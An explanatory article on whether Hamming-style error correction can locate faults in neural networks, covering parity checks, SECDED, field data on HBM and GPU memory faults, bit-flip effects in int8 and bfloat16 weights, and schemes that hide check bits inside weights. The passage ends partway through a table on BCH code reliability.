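# Can Hamming-style error correction locate faults in neural networks?

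## How a Hamming code finds one wrong bit, and what it assumes

A Hamming code adds a few check bits to a piece of binary data so that a computer can find and repair any single bit that has changed. Richard Hamming published the method in 1950, and memory chips still use it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of stored numbers called weights. The language models behind chatbots have billions of them. The weights sit in memory and pass through processors, and both occasionally get a bit wrong without reporting an error. An operator who suspects a fault in a running network would like to know which part is faulty. How well a Hamming code can help depends on how many of the assumptions that make it work for plain memory also hold for a network.

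### Parity, and why one check is not enough

Hamming (1950) set out to fix a practical problem in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*. Two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Grounds had 8,900 relays between them, and two or three failed on a typical day. The machines checked themselves, so a failure stopped the calculation rather than producing a wrong answer. This often happened at night or over a weekend, when nobody was there to restart it. According to an account from the University of St Andrews, Hamming reasoned that if a computer can tell that an error has occurred, "surely there is a way of telling where the error is". Engineers call the first ability detection and the second localisation.

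A parity check detects a single flipped bit using only one extra bit. For the data 1011, which contains three 1s, the extra bit is 1, making the number of 1s even. If any one of the five bits later flips, that number becomes odd. The check cannot locate the flipped bit because, as the University of New Brunswick's *Error Correction and the Hamming Code* explains, a flip in any position produces the same result, "bad parity". It also misses two flips, because they leave the number of 1s even.

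Hamming's step was to run several parity checks over overlapping groups of bits, with the groups chosen so that each position belongs to a different combination of them. The standard small example stores four data bits in seven positions, hence the name (7,4) code. Number the positions from 1 to 7 and write each number in binary:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
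| In binary | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| Holds | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored for data 1011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The binary digits of a position determine which checks cover it. Check A covers every position whose last digit is 1 (1, 3, 5 and 7), check B covers those whose middle digit is 1 (2, 3, 6 and 7), and check C covers those whose first digit is 1 (4, 5, 6 and 7). The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4 because each of these falls under only one check, so the encoder can set each bit without affecting the other checks.

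To store 1011, the encoder puts 1, 0, 1 and 1 into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 3, 5 and 7 now hold two 1s, which is already an even number, so position 1 gets a 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three 1s, so position 2 gets a 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold two 1s, so position 4 gets a 0. The stored word is 0110011. It is a codeword, meaning a word that passes all three checks.

Now suppose bit 5 flips, so that memory holds 0110111. The decoder, the circuit that reads the word back, repeats the three counts. Check A fails with three 1s, check B passes with four, and check C fails with three. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the results in the order C, B, A are 101, which is binary for 5, so the decoder flips bit 5 back. This list of results is called the syndrome, and Hamming arranged the groups so that it gives the position of the error as a binary number.

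### Why the syndrome names the error

Put the seven binary numbers side by side as columns and they form the code's parity-check matrix:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1&1&1&1\\0&1&1&0&0&1&1\\1&0&1&0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The syndrome of a word is $H$ times that word, with all sums taken modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If the memory should hold the codeword $c$ and an error pattern $e$ has struck it, the decoder reads $c+e$ and computes

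$$H(c+e)=Hc+He=0+He.$$

The decoding method in MIT's lecture notes *Linear Block Codes* (2012) is based on the fact that the syndrome depends only on the error, not on the data. For a single flipped bit, the syndrome is the matching column of $H$. The decoder therefore needs no copy of the original data, which is much of the method's appeal for networks with billions of weights, where a second copy would double the storage.

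The columns must therefore meet two requirements. No column can be all zeros, because a flip in that position would fail no check, and no two columns can be equal, because the decoder could not tell their positions apart. With $r$ checks there are $2^r$ possible syndromes, and the all-zeros syndrome has to mean "no error". That leaves $2^r-1$ possible columns, so $r$ checks can cover at most $2^r-1$ positions, including the check bits. Three checks can cover seven positions, and seven checks can cover 127, which is ample for the 64-bit data words of ordinary computer memory.

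The number of parity checks needed grows very slowly as the number of bits increases. One of the language models tested in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) has 6.91 billion 16-bit weights, or about 111 billion bits, and 37 parity checks would be enough to locate a single wrong bit among them.

Such a code would work only if no more than one bit in the whole model were wrong. Hamming had already noticed the trade-off in choosing a word length for a single parity check. Short words need more check bits per data bit, but long words are more likely to contain two errors. If each bit goes wrong with a small probability $p$, a word of $1/p$ bits has about an 18% chance of containing exactly two errors. Memory designers therefore cut the data into many short words and give each its own checks.

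### What two flipped bits do

If bits 3 and 6 of the stored word 0110011 flip instead of bit 5, memory holds 0100001. Checks A and C fail and check B passes, so the syndrome is 101 again.

The reading is the same as in the earlier case because the columns of the two wrong bits add up to the column of bit 5, which is correct (011 + 110 = 101). The decoder flips bit 5 and returns 0100101, which passes every check and stands for the data 0101. The computer now works with the number 5 instead of the original 11, and the repair has increased the number of wrong data bits from two to three. Engineers call such a repair of a correct bit a miscorrection.

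Bits 1 and 4 produce the same syndrome as bits 3 and 6, and so do bits 2 and 7. In the (7,4) code, every one of the 21 possible pairs of errors produces the same syndrome as some single error, because single errors already use all seven non-zero syndromes. A longer code can leave some syndromes unused. In *HARP*, Patel, Oliveira and Mutlu (2021) simulated codes with 64 data bits and seven check bits. The 71 positions use 71 of the 127 non-zero syndromes, so a pair of errors that produces one of the other 56 is at least detectable.

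They studied the Hamming codes that manufacturers build into recent memory chips and found that miscorrection makes the errors in a chip's output depend on one another, even if the memory cells fail independently. This happens because what the decoder does to one bit depends on every other bit in the word. In the worst case, three weak cells can produce errors in seven different places. Someone who maps faults from the corrected output would therefore look for defects in cells that have none.

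The usual remedy is one more parity bit, this time over the entire word. Engineers call the result SECDED, for single-error correction, double-error detection. For 0110011, which has four 1s, the eighth bit is 0. One flip makes the overall count odd and two flips leave it even, so the decoder can now separate the cases that looked alike:

| Bits flipped | Syndrome | Overall count | What the decoder does |
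|---|---|---|---|
| None | zero | even | nothing |
| One | names the position (zero means the eighth bit) | odd | flips that bit |
| Two | not zero | even | reports an error, repairs nothing |
| Three | zero or not zero | odd | flips a healthy bit |

When bits 3 and 6 flip, the syndrome is still 101, but the overall count of 1s is even, so the decoder does not act on the syndrome. The extra bit prevents a wrong correction when two bits flip, but it does not locate either error. In this eight-bit code, the decoder still treats three flips as one.

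Some codes can locate two errors, but they must distinguish every possible pair of wrong bits, as well as every single wrong bit and the case of no error. For a 72-bit word, that makes 1 + 72 + 2,556 = 2,629 cases, which require at least 12 checks, compared with seven for locating a single error.

### What the code takes for granted

The whole procedure rests on five assumptions. In memory they are so nearly true that textbooks often leave some of them unstated.

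1. Healthy data satisfy the checks exactly. The syndrome of a codeword is zero, with no tolerance and no rounding. LibreTexts' *Hamming Codes for Channel Coding* makes this the definition of the code: if healthy data left any remainder, it would mix with the contribution of the error and spoil the position. Ordinary data obey no such rule until an encoder adds check bits that make them obey it.

2. The possible faults are on a list, and each has its own syndrome. A fault is any defect or change that can make a value wrong, and the list of those a scheme must handle is its fault model. For the (7,4) code the list has seven entries, one flip per position.

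3. At most one fault occurs per word. MIT's *Coping with Bit Errors using Error Correction Codes* (2012) adopts this limit for simplicity. In its model each bit flips independently with the same probability, so two flips in one word are always possible; if that probability is small and the word is short, they are rare. The notes also warn that on real storage media errors can arrive in bursts.

4. Knowing the position fixes the repair. A bit has only one other value, so the decoder never has to ask what the correct one was.

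5. Between encoding and checking, the data only sit in storage. The same MIT notes describe storage as "communication across time": what comes out should equal what went in, and any difference is an error.

A designer can ensure that most of these assumptions hold by choosing the columns and putting the decoder in the right place. But the limit of one fault per word depends on how the hardware fails, and a plain Hamming decoder cannot tell from the syndrome whether that limit has been exceeded. How often real hardware flips several bits together has to be measured.

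### Just enough of a neural network

A network works in layers. A layer receives a row of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, and applies a simple function $f$ to each result:

$$y=f(xW),\qquad y_j=f\Big(\sum_i x_i\,w_{ij}\Big).$$

Each output $y_j$, together with the column of weights that produces it, is a neuron. With inputs 1, 4 and 2 and weights 2, −1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 4 + 6 = 4. The function $f$ is the activation function. It must be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line, because otherwise a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The outputs, also called activations, become the inputs of the next layer. Large language models group their layers into blocks, and the three models that Huang and colleagues mainly studied have between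 28 and 32 blocks each.

This casts doubt on the fifth assumption. A network stores its weights, but it also transforms its inputs, and multiplication does not preserve parity. In binary, 3 is 11 and 5 is 101, so both have an even number of 1s. But 3 × 3 = 9, or 1001, has an even number of 1s, while 5 × 5 = 25, or 11001, has an odd number. The parity of the inputs therefore doesn't determine the parity of the product. A check on arithmetic has to use sums of the numbers themselves, and those sums are subject to rounding.

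The number format a network uses also matters, because a Hamming code checks bits, while the network computes with the values those bits represent.

In int8, each weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, and a separate scale factor converts that number to the weight's actual value. With a scale of 1/128, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64, or 01000000. Flipping the top bit turns 64 into −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. Flipping any one bit of the integer changes this weight by at most 1.

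The other format, bfloat16, works like scientific notation. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven bits of mantissa (the digits after a leading 1 that nobody bothers to store), and for ordinary numbers the value is

$$\pm\,1.m\times 2^{\,e-127}.$$

In bfloat16, the weight 0.5 has exponent field 126, or 01111110. Flipping the last mantissa bit changes the weight to 0.5039. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 254 and the weight to $2^{127}$, about $1.7\times10^{38}$. Google proposed the format, and *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) explains that its exponent is wide because networks are much more sensitive to the exponent than to the mantissa. This is also roughly why a flip in the exponent does so much damage.

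*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) explains that a bit flip in an integer adds a bounded error, while a flip in an exponent multiplies the value, possibly by several orders of magnitude. Int8 weights can still be affected by the second kind of error because their scale factor is often a floating-point number, and a flip there rescales every weight that shares it.

Consistent with the arithmetic, when Huang and colleagues flipped single bits in running language models, the models recovered best with integers and worst with bfloat16. In float16, a related format with a five-bit exponent, flipping the top exponent bit of one computed value cut a small Microsoft model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions to 62.79%. Its score stayed at or above 80.46% when other bit positions were flipped.

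A parity check locates all these flips equally well, whether they barely change a weight or wreck the model. Any method that works from the network's numerical values or outputs loses this advantage, because small errors there are hard to see and enormous ones can obscure everything around them.

### Four meanings of "one corrupted component"

Hamming's component was a bit. In a network, people who speak of one corrupted component may mean any of four things.

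- A stored bit or weight. This is closest to the original problem, though even here the choice of unit matters. If a scheme names the bit, the repair is automatic. If it names only the weight, an int8 weight has 255 other possible values and a bfloat16 weight has 65,535 other bit patterns, so the scheme also needs a way to recover the right one.
- A computed value, such as one entry of a matrix product. It exists briefly and has no stored original to compare with. Its format may differ from that of the weights, too: Google Cloud describes its AI chips as multiplying in bfloat16 and accumulating the sums in 32-bit floating point.
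- A processor, or a unit inside one, such as a defective multiplier. Hamming remarked in 1950 that a calculation "passes through the same piece of equipment many, many times". One defect of this kind can therefore spoil many values, in layers that have nothing else in common.
- A functional part, such as a neuron or a layer whose output is wrong. The description fits the symptom and leaves the cause open.

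A fault at one of these levels can show up at another. A flipped weight makes its neuron's output wrong and may disturb every later layer, while a bad multiplier can make a layer look faulty although all its weights are intact. Faults also last for different lengths of time. On a code-writing test, the models Huang and colleagues studied averaged 42.43% without faults. A single flip in a computed value while the model was reading the prompt lowered the average to 40.18%, and a single flip in a weight at the same stage lowered it to 38.23%. They attribute the larger drop to the wrong weight staying in use for every word the model goes on to write, whereas the wrong value affects one pass through the network.

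Whether a Hamming-style scheme can find the faulty component may therefore depend on the level and on what the investigator has available. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) presents a tool for tracing flipped bits in language models. With a clean copy of the model for comparison, the tool can narrow the search from block to layer to weight to bit. Without one, it can only narrow the search to a block, which contains roughly 200 million weights in a model of seven billion.

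## Deciding which faults the checks must tell apart

The more faults a designer includes in the fault model, the more checks the scheme needs. Locating any one or two flips in a 72-bit memory word takes at least 12 checks, as the previous section showed. If double flips only occur in neighbouring bits, there are 71 possible pairs instead of 2,556. Adding the 72 single flips and the case of no flip gives 1 + 72 + 71 = 144 cases, for which 8 checks could be enough. A SECDED code for the same word already uses 8. But a code built on that assumption can miscorrect two flips that are further apart, so the designer needs evidence of how faults group together on the real hardware.

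### What independent flips would look like

The simplest guess is that each bit fails on its own. Suppose that each bit of a 72-bit word is wrong with probability $p=10^{-9}$ when the processor reads it. To a very good approximation,

$$P(\text{one flip})\approx 72p=7.2\times10^{-8},\qquad P(\text{two flips})\approx\frac{72\cdot71}{2}\,p^2\approx2.6\times10^{-15}.$$

There is then about one double flip for every 28 million single flips (a ratio of $3.6\times10^{-8}$). At that rate, nobody would use a check bit for double flips.

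If 1% of fault events hit two bits of the same word because the two bits share a circuit, double flips become about 280,000 times as common as they would be if flips were independent. The model with 6.91 billion weights from the previous section fills about 1.73 billion such words, each with 64 data bits and 8 check bits. At this $p$, about 124 of the words contain a single flip. If flips are independent, the chance that any word contains two is about four in a million, but with the 1% share, the expected number of words with two flips is about one.

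The independence assumption becomes less accurate as memory becomes more reliable. At $p=10^{-12}$ it predicts one double-bit error for every 28 billion single-bit errors, but a shared circuit still corrupts two bits whenever it fails. A designer therefore most needs to know what share of fault events hit several bits at once, which can't be calculated from $p$.

### Memory faults in the field

The weights of a large model usually sit in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor. Each chip contains many banks, and a bank is a grid of cells arranged in rows and columns. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, analysed over two years of error logs from more than 60,000 HBM2 devices in nineteen data centres. They found errors in 1,430 banks:

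| Where the errors were | Share of faulty banks |
|---|---|
| One cell | 50.0% |
| Two unrelated cells | 4.69% |
| Mostly along one or more columns | 29.2% |
| Mostly along one or more rows | 4.97% |
| No clear pattern | 11.1% |

A fault in the top line can affect several bits, so it may be too much for a single-fault scheme. A cell here is an address, and each cell holds several bits, according to Gu, Gu and colleagues in *Cordial*. Wu and colleagues also looked separately at banks whose only errors were uncorrectable and occurred during operation. In 47.6% of those banks, all the errors were in a single cell. Memory that can correct one flipped bit reports an uncorrectable error only when more than one bit is wrong, so these are multi-bit faults at one address.

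How well a Hamming code can locate a fault depends heavily on whether a row or a column fails. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cerberus* that a column fault typically flips one bit per memory access, while a row fault can disturb several bits in the same access. A column fault may therefore damage thousands of words but flip only one bit in each, so a separate code for each word can locate the flips, whereas a row fault can put several flips into one word.

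The cause is shared wiring. Small circuits called sub-wordline drivers switch on the cells of a row, and each driver serves many neighbouring cells. When a driver fails, all of its cells can go wrong together. Kim and colleagues put the size of these groups at 8 to 32 bits per access. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 bits for a typical driver in HBM3, a later generation whose built-in correction can repair only 16 bits.

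Gu and colleagues studied more than 80,000 HBM devices in clusters that train large models and found a different mix of faults from Wu and colleagues. In 68.2% of the banks with serious uncorrectable errors, the errors lay in one narrow band of neighbouring rows. Only 7.3% were failures of a whole column. The results differ partly because Wu's single-row category requires several bad cells in the same row, while Gu's category includes errors spread across a band of adjacent rows. The devices and the selection of banks also differ. I would not apply either set of percentages to another machine, but neither looks like independent flips scattered over a chip.

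These groups can get past manufacturers' built-in protection. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's figures for a 54-day run training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 processors. Uncorrectable errors in the HBM3 memory, which already had two layers of error correction, interrupted the run 72 times, an average of once every 18 hours.

Radiation tests are a third source of evidence. Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, put the HBM2 memory of a graphics processor (GPU) in a neutron beam. The beam damaged some cells, causing intermittent errors that would not have occurred in normal use, so the researchers filtered these out. The remaining multi-bit errors were again clustered, which they attributed to the structure of the memory. They then designed codes around the observed patterns, and the best of these reduced the risk of an unnoticed error by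 up to five orders of magnitude with no more check bits than SECDED.

### One defective circuit, many wrong values

Memory logs contain only the errors that a check detected. A defective arithmetic circuit often leaves no entry, because the calculation finishes normally but gives the wrong answer. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Llama 3's training and that Google encountered it every week or two while training Gemini.

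Such reports show that the problem exists, but not what the wrong values look like. To find out, Tung and colleagues simulated an NVIDIA data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, but with only two of its processing blocks. In each run they held one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 while the GPU ran one of 63 small test programs, such as additions or matrix products. They then compared the output with that of a fault-free run. The runs took more than three million simulator hours.

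About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and produced about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per stuck point. Of these values, 50.68% had every bit at zero, 48.31% were ordinary-looking numbers, and 1.01% were infinities or the special code for "not a number". Software often screens for that last group, but this check would miss about 99% of the wrong values.

Among the ordinary-looking numbers, single-bit flips accounted for at most 40% of cases, whichever unit contained the fault. Flips were also more common in the low-order bits than in the exponent. Tung and colleagues contrast the 40% figure with measurements from Alibaba's CPUs, where 72% to 98% of corruptions were single-bit flips. GPUs and CPUs may differ, or the gap may come from comparing a simulation with a working fleet. There is too little field data on GPUs to tell which.

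A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 and shares its circuits among them in a fixed rotation, so the wrong values from a bad circuit appeared at regular intervals. The pattern repeated every 16 addresses for faults in the unit that multiplies matrices, and every 4 for some faults in the ordinary arithmetic unit.

If a GPU assigns 4,096 results to 32 lanes in turn and lane 5 has a defective multiplier, results 5, 37, 69 and so on may all be wrong, 128 in total. If the scheme treats each computed value as a component, it then faces 128 simultaneous faults, and a single-fault code can't locate them. If it treats each lane as a component, there is only one fault, and the spacing of the errors points to it. Tung and colleagues suggest using this periodicity to help locate faults.

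A stuck point in the control logic, which schedules the work, often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processing block's output. Errors this widespread give less information about where the fault is, so the processor is the only component worth identifying.

The simulation has limits that matter for a fault model. Each run contained one defect by design, so the results can't be used to estimate how often two defects coincide. The defects were permanent, and the researchers used the stuck-at model because commercial simulators generally don't support more realistic ones. They argue that the circuit's wiring largely determines the pattern of errors, whatever the exact defect. The large share of zeros needs more caution, because the output memory started out full of zeros and any fault that prevented a result from being written left a zero behind. On a busy GPU, the same fault would presumably leave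 an old number there, which is much harder to spot.

### One fault, many error reports

A wrong weight also spreads, though in a different shape. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it uses the same weights for every token. Suppose the weight $w_{ij}$ is wrong by an amount $\delta$. For token $t$, the sum that feeds neuron $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta_{t,j}=x_{t,i}\,\delta,$$

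where $x_{t,i}$ is the token's value at input $i$. With a prompt of 500 tokens, up to 500 sums are wrong, all belonging to the same neuron. Their errors rise and fall with input $i$, and vanish whenever that input is zero. Someone who counts wrong values would see hundreds of faults, although reloading one weight would remove them all.

Hardware logs have the same problem. Wu and colleagues counted more than 466 million correctable errors from just 10,817 cells, or about 43,000 per cell. Uncorrectable errors also came in bursts. In banks with more than one, the next followed within an hour in 83.3% of cases.

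*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more extreme concentration of errors in Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 processors. Over 855 days, its A40 and A100 GPUs logged 38,905 memory errors that the hardware failed to confine to the affected program. One GPU produced 99% of them. One error persisted for 17 days and filled the logs with over a million duplicate lines. The researchers merged identical messages that arrived within five seconds of each other, so the total excludes the worst of the repetition. When they left out the GPUs with the most errors of each type, the average time between errors on a node (one of the machine's computers) rose from 67 to 190 hours.

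Their H100 data are much more limited, with ten double-bit errors and five failed attempts to replace a faulty memory row with a spare, on GPUs that were new and lightly used. The data confirm that multi-bit errors occur on H100s, but are too few to estimate a rate.

Delta's logs also show that the part reporting an error may not be the faulty one. When communication with a GPU's power-management unit failed, an error in the memory-management unit followed 82% of the time. About 16% of errors on the links between GPUs involved two or more GPUs. An investigator who replaced every part that reported an error would therefore replace some healthy ones.

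A persistent fault is in one way easier to identify than a one-off flip in a computed value, because the checks have many chances to observe it instead of only one. A faint or ambiguous result can become clear when the same pattern returns.

### How much a flipped bit changes a weight

A check on numerical values can miss small errors, so its fault model also needs a minimum size.

Bit flips in int8 weights cause a modest range of changes. Flipping the lowest bit changes the stored integer by 1 step, and the change doubles with each higher bit, reaching 128 steps at the sign bit. A check that detects a change of one step would therefore catch all eight possible single-bit flips in a weight, while one that detects only changes of 32 steps or more would still catch the largest three.

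In bfloat16 the sizes hardly belong on one scale. Ko and colleagues work out the general rule. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit $k$ multiplies or divides the weight by $2^{2^k}$. Flipping a mantissa bit never changes an ordinary weight by more than half its value. Here is what happens to a weight of 0.01, which bfloat16 stores as roughly 0.01001:

| Bit flipped | New value |
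|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01001 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $3.4\times10^{36}$ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about $5.4\times10^{-22}$ |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.16 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.0139 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.01007, a change of about 0.6% |

Only one of the sixteen bit flips produces an enormous number. This is typical, because the highest exponent bit is 0 for every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, and most weights in a trained network are far smaller than that. The second-highest exponent bit is 1 for all but the smallest of these weights, so flipping it reduces them almost to zero.

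Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate values of three bfloat16 models, with 100 trials at each error rate. ResNet-50, an image classifier, was essentially unaffected up to a rate of $10^{-9}$ per bit, but its accuracy had collapsed in most runs at $10^{-7}$. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, already performed worse at $10^{-10}$ and did no better than chance in every trial by $10^{-9}$. The researchers suspect that the design of language models makes them more fragile, because one corrupted value can persist and spread through later layers.

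Size alone may explain much of the difference, though. The expected number of flipped top exponent bits among the weights is the number of weights times the error rate. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so we would expect 0.25 such flips at $10^{-8}$ and 2.5 at $10^{-7}$. For a model with 8 billion weights, we would expect 0.8 at $10^{-10}$ and 8 at $10^{-9}$. Both models fail at about the point where one such flip becomes likely. The design of language models may still matter, but a comparison at equal error rates cannot separate its effect from that of size.

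The size of a change to a weight does not always predict the damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues reported that setting a single, specific weight to zero could destroy a language model's ability to produce text and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. They called such weights super weights and could find them with a single pass through the model. Setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own magnitude, which is tiny next to the $10^{36}$ in the table, and flipping its second-highest exponent bit has almost the same effect as setting it to zero. A fault model with one minimum size for all weights could therefore leave out some of the most harmful faults, so super weights need a lower minimum.

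### Writing the fault model

A designer can now write the fault model as five entries, preferably before choosing any code.

1. **Component.** Name the unit that the scheme has to identify, and choose it so that one physical cause counts as one fault. In the example of the bad multiplier, that means the lane, not the 128 wrong results. The choice should also match what the operator can do. An operator can rewrite a weight, but the usual answer to a defective multiplier is to stop using the GPU.

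2. **Number of simultaneous faults.** Give a limit together with the region it covers, such as one fault per 72-bit word or one bad lane per matrix product. Decide too what the scheme should do beyond the limit, which will usually be to report an error and repair nothing.

3. **Grouping.** List the things that fail together: the 32 bits behind a memory driver, every sixteenth output of a matrix unit, or all the int8 weights that share a scale factor. Field data help here only with accidents. An attacker who flips bits deliberately can choose combinations that no log would ever contain.

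4. **Smallest size that matters.** Derive it from the effect on the model's answers. For most bfloat16 weights, a change of 0.6% is probably not worth locating, and trying to catch it may lead to false alarms from rounding. A later layer may also shrink an error or remove it altogether, so a limit that is right for a weight may be wrong for the network's output.

5. **Persistence.** State whether the fault disappears after one calculation, remains until someone reloads the weights, or lasts as long as the hardware. This determines which repeat tests are informative. If a GPU has a permanently defective multiplier, running the same calculation on it twice may give the same wrong answer both times, so the second run has to use different hardware or at least a different assignment of work to circuits.

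## Locating a flipped bit in stored weights

Because a syndrome depends only on the error, a memory code works equally well for a payroll file and for the weights of a language model. It locates and repairs single flips using a known amount of extra storage. Clusters of flips, deliberate faults, and memories with no room for check bits are harder to handle.

### SECDED on eight weights

Eight int8 weights fill 64 bits. SECDED adds eight check bits, or 12.5% more storage, in a layout that extends the seven-bit example. Positions are numbered from 1 to 71, with check bits in positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The data bits fill the other 64 positions in order, and a 72nd bit makes the total number of 1s even. The first weight occupies positions 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 to 12, and the fifth occupies positions 39 to 46, each with its highest bit first.

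When software writes the weights, the memory controller (the circuit that handles reads and writes) calculates the check bits and stores all 72 bits. It repeats the checks at every read. Suppose the fifth weight is 64 (01000000) and its top bit flips in storage, turning it into −64. The flipped bit is in position 39, which is 0100111 in binary, so the checks in positions 32, 4, 2 and 1 fail. The other three pass, and the total number of 1s is odd. The controller flips bit 39 back and sends the original weights to the processor.

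If the lowest bit of the same weight, in position 46, also flips, the two columns add up to 0001001, or 9. Position 9 belongs to the first weight, so a plain Hamming decoder would change that undamaged weight by 8. The 72nd bit prevents this miscorrection, and the controller reports an uncorrectable error instead.

The error report still narrows the fault down to eight weights, because it concerns one word at a known address. Detecting an error without correcting it is more useful for weights than for most data. Weights stay the same while a model answers questions, so the operator can reload the damaged part from the file on disk. Most data changes as a program runs, so nobody has a clean copy of the damaged word.

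How much the operator learns about an error's location depends on the hardware. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA GPUs whose driver logs the byte address of each uncorrectable error but only counts corrected ones. The error-correction circuit computes the exact position of every flip it repairs, but the driver doesn't report it, so a weak cell that flips repeatedly would show up only as a rising count.

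GPUs also tend to use longer words than the one above. According to Ko and colleagues, modern GPU memory has 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, which halves the storage overhead to 6.25%. This code can repair only one flip per 256 data bits instead of one per 64, but it is much better at detecting errors it cannot repair. When many bits change at random, the check results are close to random too. The 72-bit word has 256 possible results, and 72 of them look like a single flip, so about 28% of such words would be miscorrected. With 16 check bits, there are 65,536 possible results, of which 272 look like a single flip, or about 0.4%.

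### Hiding the check bits inside the weights

Some devices have no spare memory for check bits, so several groups have stored them inside the weights, in bits that contribute little to the network's answers. This requires preserving the network's performance rather than minimising the number of wrong bits, as ordinary error correction does. Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020) pursued this goal in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*. They used reinforcement learning to choose a subset of important bits and protected only those.

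*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan et al., 2019) stores check bits in spare bits within the weights. In int8, the top two bits are equal for every whole number from −64 to 63 (37 is 00100101 and −37 is 11011011), so the second bit adds no information. The paper's training step keeps the first seven weights in every group of eight within this range. Their seven spare bits hold check bits for the group's other 57 bits, and 64 bits is the longest word for which seven check bits can provide SECDED. After a read, the decoder repairs any single flip and copies each small weight's sign bit back into the spare position. The protection takes no extra memory, but it requires training the network to keep those weights small.

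Lee and Yang avoided that step in *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (2022). Their method stores each weight as a sign and a magnitude. Most weights are near zero, so the high bits of the magnitude are rarely used and can hold the check bits. According to Ko and colleagues, each 64-bit block holds 50 data bits and 14 check bits, enough to correct any two flips. On average, Lee and Yang's networks kept their accuracy at error rates 15.1 times as high as Guan's method could withstand.

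A limit of two flips per block is still low if the flips come in clusters. Ko and colleagues simulated faults that each scrambled 16 neighbouring bits, and value-aware parity repaired only 0.2% of the faults. It flagged nearly all the rest as uncorrectable, which is enough for an operator who can reload the weights but of little use on a device that can't.

An older method called weight nulling uses one check bit per weight, which replaces the weight's lowest bit. If the parity is wrong, the decoder sets the weight to zero. This locates the faulty weight but not the flipped bit, and it misses any even number of flips in the same weight. Zero is a reasonable substitute for most weights because most are small, but zeroing a super weight would severely damage the network's performance.

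The most recent schemes are E3-CODE, which Kamineni and colleagues presented in 2026, and SANAI, which Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, published later the same year. Two of SANAI's authors had also worked on E3-CODE. They describe the earlier scheme as treating every layer and every bit position alike and keeping the check bits next to the data. Their comparison gives these accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, when errors arrive in bursts:

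| Method | 1.5% of bits wrong | 3% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 75.9% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Value-aware parity | 75.9% | 75.1% | 65.1% |
| E3-CODE | 75.9% | 75.8% | 70.0% |
| E3-CODE-H, a stronger variant | 76.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| SANAI | 82.2% | 81.6% | 80.5% |

SANAI's figures start higher because Rahaman and colleagues used a better ResNet-50, which scored 82.8% without errors. A fairer measure is the share of original accuracy each network kept. Over eight combinations of network and test, at the 6% rate, this share was 0.72 for E3-CODE, 0.94 for E3-CODE-H and 0.97 for SANAI. The gap between E3-CODE-H and SANAI is small and may be partly due to how Rahaman and colleagues placed the errors.

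All of these codes work on bits. A designer can also make the weights satisfy linear equations over the real numbers, as *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) does, but the checks must then allow for rounding error.

### How SANAI chooses what to protect

Flipping all five lower bits of an int8 weight changes the stored integer by at most 31, which is less than the change from flipping any one of the top three bits. SANAI therefore corrects only the top three to five bits of a weight.

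SANAI protects only some of a network's layers. To find the fragile ones, Rahaman and colleagues flipped 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. A few early or narrow layers were fragile, and these held a small share of the weights. In most tests of image classifiers, SANAI protected the most fragile 20% to 40% of the weights. The check bits go into the lowest bits of the remaining layers, where changing a weight by one step hardly matters. The encoder writes them according to a secret key, and nobody can read them back without it.

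For the correction itself, SANAI uses a BCH code, from a family that extends Hamming's idea to several errors per codeword. Suppose a code can correct any $t$ errors in $n$ bits. If each bit is wrong with probability $p$, a codeword contains $np$ errors on average, so the code is only reliable when $np$ is comfortably below $t$, or in other words when $p$ is below $t/n$. Three hypothetical codes show what this means when 6% of the bits are wrong:

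| The code corrects | $t/n$ | Average number of errors | Chance that a codeword has too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 100 bits | 10% | 6 | about 4% |
| 15 errors in 300 bits | 5% | 18 | about 72% |
| 100 errors in 1,000 bits | 10% | 60 | less than one in a million |

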